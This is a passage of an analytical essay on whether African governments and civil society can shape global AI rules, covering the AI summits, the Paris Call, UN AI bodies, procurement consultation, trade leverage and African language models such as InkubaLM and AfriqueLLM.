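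Soft law can also work outside engineering if people have a strong reason to comply. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish work only from scientists who follow agreed standards. But about two-thirds of the AI programs he and Gutierrez counted had no public mechanism to ensure they were carried out. He also concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

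The Kisumu group has that difficulty. Testing filters in Dholuo would cost companies money and earn them little. The forum's summary might include a line about respecting linguistic diversity, which every company attending could endorse without testing its filters.

### The AI summits and the Paris Call

Civil society's access to the AI summits has improved since Bletchley Park in 2023, where it was very limited. The Paris summit of February 2025 had a multistakeholder steering committee, but Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* mentions criticism that the official event included very few civil society groups, and even fewer from poorer regions. The Indian government went further at the New Delhi summit by putting civil society sessions on the main programme and opening the summit to the public.

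But civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. The Global Network Initiative describes a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but stays largely outside agenda-setting and decision-making. The organisation is not neutral, since it campaigns for a larger role for such groups and held its own event in New Delhi. Still, its complaint about that day is specific, and the contrast with the open sessions is hard to dismiss.

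*India AI Impact Summit*, from the Ugandan digital rights organisation CIPESA, says that African voices were under-represented at a summit meant to promote cooperation within the Global South. Its author, Nalwoga, also points to problems on the African side, including weak coordination among governments, companies and civil society.

Signing a forum's statement may not give much influence either. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries backed a statement warning against "market concentration" in AI, and that the African Union Commission also signed it. DW (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused. African officials had therefore signed a warning that the home country of most of the largest AI companies rejected. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, but its commitments are voluntary.

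A much smaller group produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. About 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies, joined the talks in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Six countries and ten companies signed, which leaves nearly all African governments outside the agreement. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The text says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). That sentence covers three of Sambuli's four kinds of participant but omits civil society.

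The Paris Call fits her description of a retreat into exclusive company, but it counts against her idea that such gatherings take "the real decisions". The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and keeping the meeting small gave it no power over them.

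Britain now wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, South Africa and the African Union, so the move could bring in governments that the Paris Call left out. It could also be forum-shopping, but only if Britain is seeking a more favourable result, which the change of venue alone doesn't prove.

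### Forums and negotiations between states

Sambuli's last point is that the relationship between multistakeholder forums and negotiations between states is unsettled. A proposal that a forum approves may still have no way to become law unless a government takes it up.

Calandro's 2015 research supports Sambuli's claim that governments left out of multistakeholder forums often prefer to negotiate with other states. He found that the least developed countries were more comfortable in the International Telecommunication Union, where only states are full members, than in the Internet Governance Forum. The union gave them technical help, and its African members could influence outcomes by voting as a bloc. At the forum, many stayed largely silent when others set the agenda. African governments can evidently act together when an institution rewards it, though Sambuli later said it is hard to get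 three of them to share a position.

State negotiations can also end without a decision. Amandeep Singh Gill led three years of UN discussions on autonomous weapons, which produced some agreed principles but no treaty. At the April 2021 session he argued that treaties on AI would be hard to reach and that governments should focus on "a more flexible palette of norms". Multistakeholder bodies may not do better. Christina Colclough, then on the board of the Global Partnership on AI, said at the same session that she had seen resistance within the partnership to any form of joint regulation.

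Eileen Donahoe's objection to leaving civil society out of such talks matters most for people whose own government mistreats them. On the April 2021 panel, Sambuli said that controlling information was the biggest question for governments that want to keep power, and that AI tools could help them oppress people. Even at a multistakeholder meeting, who attends depends partly on the host government. When the Internet Governance Forum met in Saudi Arabia in 2024, civil society's share of participants fell to 12% from 24% the year before. Estherhuysen explains that many groups worried about travelling to, or appearing to support, a country they felt did not respect digital rights.

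Kenya's presence at a meeting therefore does not necessarily give the group in Kisumu a voice there. The University of Toronto (2026) lists Kenya's president, William Ruto, among the guests expected at the G7 summit in June 2026, which included a working lunch with business leaders on deploying AI. In the hypothetical case, the group asks its government to raise the issue of the Dholuo filters at meetings like this. But some of the posts the group has recorded come from politicians allied with the government, and the ministry decides that the companies should handle the matter.

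## What Sambuli proposes and whether it would change who writes the rules

Most of Sambuli's proposals would work outside the forums she criticises. At the Carnegie Council panel in April 2021, she suggested ways for African governments to use the power they already have as buyers of technology and trading partners. Her TED talk four years later is about how people should build AI.

### Consulting people before a government buys AI

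Christina Colclough, who was in the audience, asked Sambuli about auditing AI systems. Sambuli replied that audits are only one part of governance, and that people tend to leave them until a system has already done harm. For example, she said that before a government buys an AI system for welfare, it should involve the communities the system is supposed to serve. They don't need technical training, she said, because they are "experts in their lived experience".

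This is the most practical of her proposals because a ministry would be using its power as a customer, and a company that wants the contract has to meet the conditions even if it has no office in the country. Kenya, for example, could refuse to buy a system for detecting benefit fraud until the supplier had tested it on claims written in Dholuo, and no foreign government would have to agree. A member of the UN's AI panel has since given African countries similar advice, recommending that they identify their communities' problems before deciding what data, infrastructure and technology to acquire (Whitehead, 2026, *UN AI Panel Member*).

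But the method covers only what governments buy. Facebook doesn't need a ministry's contract to operate in Kisumu, so the method wouldn't change its filters. And a government that wants a surveillance system has little reason to consult the people it plans to watch.

Consultation can also be too rushed to matter. The African Union held short-notice online sessions on its AI strategy from 19 to 24 April 2024 and closed its comment forms the next day. The civil society groups Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, writing with Shilongo for the Mozilla Foundation, objected that urgency "does not exempt the requirement for full participation and transparency".

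Warren Hero, a South African technologist on the 2021 panel, described a project in Botswana that recorded kgotla, the meetings where communities discuss their affairs, and used language software to bring what people said into the legislative process. This could reach people who would never fill in an online form, but it depends on the software interpreting their words correctly and on whoever decides which remarks to pass on to legislators.

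### Bargaining with data and trade

Sambuli also wanted African policymakers to "eke out a space at the table" at places such as the World Economic Forum. They would face the obstacles she listed five months later in her article on forums. But she pointed to one source of leverage, which is that AI developers want diverse data and Africa has an enormous diversity of people. A health ministry could, for instance, demand a share of the benefits before it let a company train a model on patients' records. The ministry would have less leverage if the company could get similar records from a neighbouring country.

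She thought African governments had more leverage in trade talks. The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, so even a small member can hold up a new agreement, which no participant in the Internet Governance Forum can do. But a member that can block a rule can't necessarily write one, and other members can negotiate in a smaller group. Colclough had asked about e-commerce discussions of this kind, "on the fringes" of the WTO. A country that stays out of such a deal doesn't have to follow it, but if it joins later, the text will already be written. Sambuli called the WTO a useful lens on how hard it is to implement a recommendation.

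The African Continental Free Trade Area would let governments bargain together. A technology company might ignore one country's conditions but would find it harder to give up the whole continent. Sambuli suspected that some outside powers would feel threatened if the continent got "its act together". The African Union adopted a protocol on digital trade for the area in February 2024, so part of the legal framework now exists. Governments still have to ratify and apply it, which will be hard if they agree as rarely as she says.

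This proposal is also in tension with her warning against carrying a system from one African country to another, because a single market needs common rules. The two are compatible if the common rules cover procedure. For example, all members could agree to consult affected communities before buying an AI system, and each could then decide what to buy. A single AI welfare system for the whole continent, however, would repeat the mistake she warns against.

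### Elephants, grass and ubuntech

Sambuli's TED talk is dated April 2025, the same month as TED's annual conference, which ran from 7 to 11 April according to Corporate Event News' *Humanity Reimagined* (2025). She opens with the proverb "When elephants fight, it's the grass that suffers". The elephants are powerful states and companies, and the grass is the people, places and ecosystems they trample. She asks her audience to pay less attention to the elephants' strength and more to what the grass needs. Real elephants can also improve the landscape they live in, and she thinks powerful countries and companies could do the same.

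Sambuli uses the name Ubuntech for technology guided by ubuntu, or utu in East Africa, the idea that people are human through their relationships with others and with nature. On that basis, she rejects the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil belongs to whoever has the right to drill for it, but data, in her account, records people's lives and cultures. She therefore argues that developers should get informed consent, let communities take part in decisions and recognise their ownership of datasets. She is especially concerned with languages and indigenous knowledge, such as what rural women know about farming and medicine.

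AI companies would have to accept these limits voluntarily, or governments would have to impose them. A reader commenting on They Say / I Blog thought persuading powerful companies and governments would be the hardest part, because they gain from speed and ownership. Another pointed out that a company can invite all kinds of people to a meeting and still make every important decision itself. Sambuli made much the same complaint about forums in 2021.

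Community ownership is also hard to define. A village might agree on terms for sharing its knowledge of a medicinal plant, but nobody can consent on behalf of Swahili's roughly 150 million speakers, who live in several countries. Data protection law doesn't solve this, because it mainly protects individuals, and no individual owns a language.

### Masakhane and InkubaLM

Sambuli's examples of a better approach are Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and InkubaLM, a small language model from the South African start-up Lelapa AI. Masakhane works across 30 countries. Authorship usually goes only to the researchers who write a paper, but Masakhane credits many kinds of contribution, so a translator or someone who collects recordings can also be an author. This changes who gets recognition for the research, though it doesn't decide who may use the results.

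InkubaLM has about 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa, which have roughly 364 million speakers, according to ITWeb. The developers named it after the dung beetle, which can move 250 times its own weight.

Tonja, Dossou and colleagues (2024), in *InkubaLM*, compared it with six other open models, which had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Higher scores are better in every row:

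| Test | InkubaLM | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in Swahili | 42.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging sentiment, average of three languages | 30.9 | 34.9 |
| Translating from English, average of five languages | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Translating into English, average of five languages | 6.8 | 17.1 |
| AfriMMLU (general knowledge) | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| AfriXNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.5 | 41.5 |

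The Swahili sentiment result is impressive because InkubaLM beat models nearly twenty times its size. The other results are much weaker. AfriMMLU questions have four possible answers and AfriXNLI questions have three, so guessing would score about 25 and 33 respectively, and InkubaLM did hardly better. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), a later project to adapt a larger model, tested InkubaLM separately on AfriXNLI, where it averaged 32.9.

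The talk praises the model for its strong sentiment analysis and its consistency across languages. But on sentiment, it ranked first of the seven models in Swahili and last in Hausa. Its scores on the two multiple-choice tests were consistent across languages, but a model that guessed in every language would also score consistently.

InkubaLM also falls short of ubuntech's standard for data. Tonja and colleagues collected their training text from public repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which does not involve asking the communities whose languages it records. They then released their own datasets publicly so that other researchers could build on them, though Google or Alibaba can presumably use them too. Open release helps small African laboratories but makes it hard for a community to control what happens to its data.

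More recent models do much better, and the best of them are built on foreign models. For *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on about 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from 20 African languages. The best result came from Alibaba's Qwen 3, which had little African-language training to begin with. The average score of its 14-billion-parameter version across seven tests rose from 40.3 to 63.6. That version scored 49.0 on AfriXNLI, well above InkubaLM, although the two studies used different languages and prompts.

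Languages left out of the training barely improved. Dholuo was not among the 20 included. Setswana, the main language of Botswana, was included but had the least text, which is a concern for a project that relies on software to follow what people say at kgotla meetings. When the researchers added 30 more languages in a further experiment, average scores on the new languages they could test rose from 32.0 to 48.6, with no loss in the original 20. Progress therefore depends partly on which languages someone decides to include.

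The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) compared three popular models on languages from around the world and found that African languages had the lowest average scores on all of them. It also found that proprietary models tend to outperform open ones, so a Hausa speaker who wants the most capable assistant will probably still use one that an American company controls.

### Whether local models give a country any say

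Training a language model has indirect benefits. It does not give a country a vote on the EU's AI Act, and Meta does not have to change its terms of service when Lelapa releases a model. But the hypothetical group in Kisumu could train a small model on the violent posts it has collected and then count how many similar posts the platforms miss. Companies would find those figures harder to dismiss than a one-minute speech about linguistic diversity. Even if companies ignored the figures, a regulator or a journalist could use them.

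Small models make this kind of work affordable. Lelapa later ran a contest to shrink InkubaLM, and one entrant cut it to 40 million parameters, about a tenth of its original size. All five winners were African, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. That is good evidence of local expertise, which a government needs to question a supplier's claims or negotiate a technical standard.

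Expertise can also lead to a seat on an official body. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, started the Africa AI Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* lists ministers from countries including Kenya and Nigeria alongside eight independent members, including Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Other independent members work for the Gates Foundation and for the Middle East and Africa arm of Orange, a French telecoms company, so Sambuli's question about the influence of funders and large companies also applies to the council.

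Lelapa relied on American technology companies to build InkubaLM. It trained the model for 16 days on eight Nvidia chips in a Google data centre in Asia. Microsoft provided the computing credits, and Tonja and colleagues write that the work "would not have been possible" without them. Microsoft credits also supported AfriqueLLM. The developers keep the models they have made, though. Alibaba could stop publishing new versions of Qwen, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, a country that depends on someone else's cable can lose its connection.

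### The United Nations route

Sambuli has written that only states can enforce an agreement, and the UN now has two bodies through which they discuss AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, as Sambuli did on the UN panel of 2018. No more than two may come from the same country. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other participants. Its first meeting is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

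Every African state has a seat in the General Assembly, and the United States has no veto there. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States voted against. African governments and their partners could therefore set up the panel over the objections of the country with the most powerful AI industry, but they can't make that country follow the panel's findings. The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary that no state has to act on.

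Some civil society groups fear that Africa will remain on the margins anyway. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, written for the Dialogue, argues that current conditions could steer AI toward the interests of "a handful of powerful states, actors, and private interests". It says Africa risks being excluded from both developing and governing AI. The centre takes its categories of risk, including data centres' use of energy and water, from the African Union's AI strategy. The strategy has therefore served as the advocacy tool its sponsors wanted, though states can choose whether to respond to the submission.

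The AI for Good Global Commission gives Africa a more visible role. Africans hold eight of its forty seats, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is a co-chair (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*). Africans have had about the same share of seats on the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group, with disputed results. Having a president as co-chair carries weight with other governments but doesn't ensure that his critics at home are heard.

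In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia as well as China and Russia, also called for global AI governance with the UN at its centre. This gives African members powerful allies in arguing that all states should take part. Some of those allies also have reasons to prefer a system in which governments speak for everyone and civil society has little independent standing.

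On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to go further and develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Independent oversight would give the UN process a way to check what states and companies do, which it now lacks. But his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to agree, including the US government, which opposed even a panel of scientists.

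### Ownership of computing power

Some people who share Sambuli's concerns think Africa needs to own more of the technology and that a say over the rules will count for little until it does. In *'Not Even a Producer of Data'*, Whitehead (2026) reports the researcher Yves Kokou's view that African countries should not settle for consuming AI, using its solutions or even producing data. This view also challenges ubuntech, because a community may own its dataset and give full consent but still be supplying raw material to a foreign company that owns the resulting model.

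Smart Africa's leadership has said that more than 1,000 African start-ups rely on foreign AI models, according to Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*. If a model's owner raises prices or withdraws from a country, those businesses may have to change their products or close. A declaration about inclusive AI wouldn't help them, but a good alternative model that ran on African servers might.

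The argument is persuasive about bargaining power, but ownership and rules are hard to separate. A data centre in Nairobi would probably run on American-designed chips, and US export law governs where the most advanced ones can go. Rules also affect who can own things. Egypt's competition authority, for example, set conditions on Uber's purchase of Careem. And an African government with its own computing power could monitor its citizens without a foreign company's help. People there would need enforceable limits on their government whoever owned the machines.

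The new Africa Public Interest AI Council intends to advise governments on such limits. Njaaga writes in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that its advice will cover technology rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks AI poses to democracy. Unlike the ministers on Smart Africa's council, its members can't put their own advice into effect. By Malcolm's test, the new council could still have real influence if governments had to respond to its recommendations.

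*New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) connects the council's launch with Kenya's 2027 election. This is a difficult place to start because, if the council recommends limits on politicians' use of AI in the campaign, it will be asking a government to restrain itself while that government's members are running for office.
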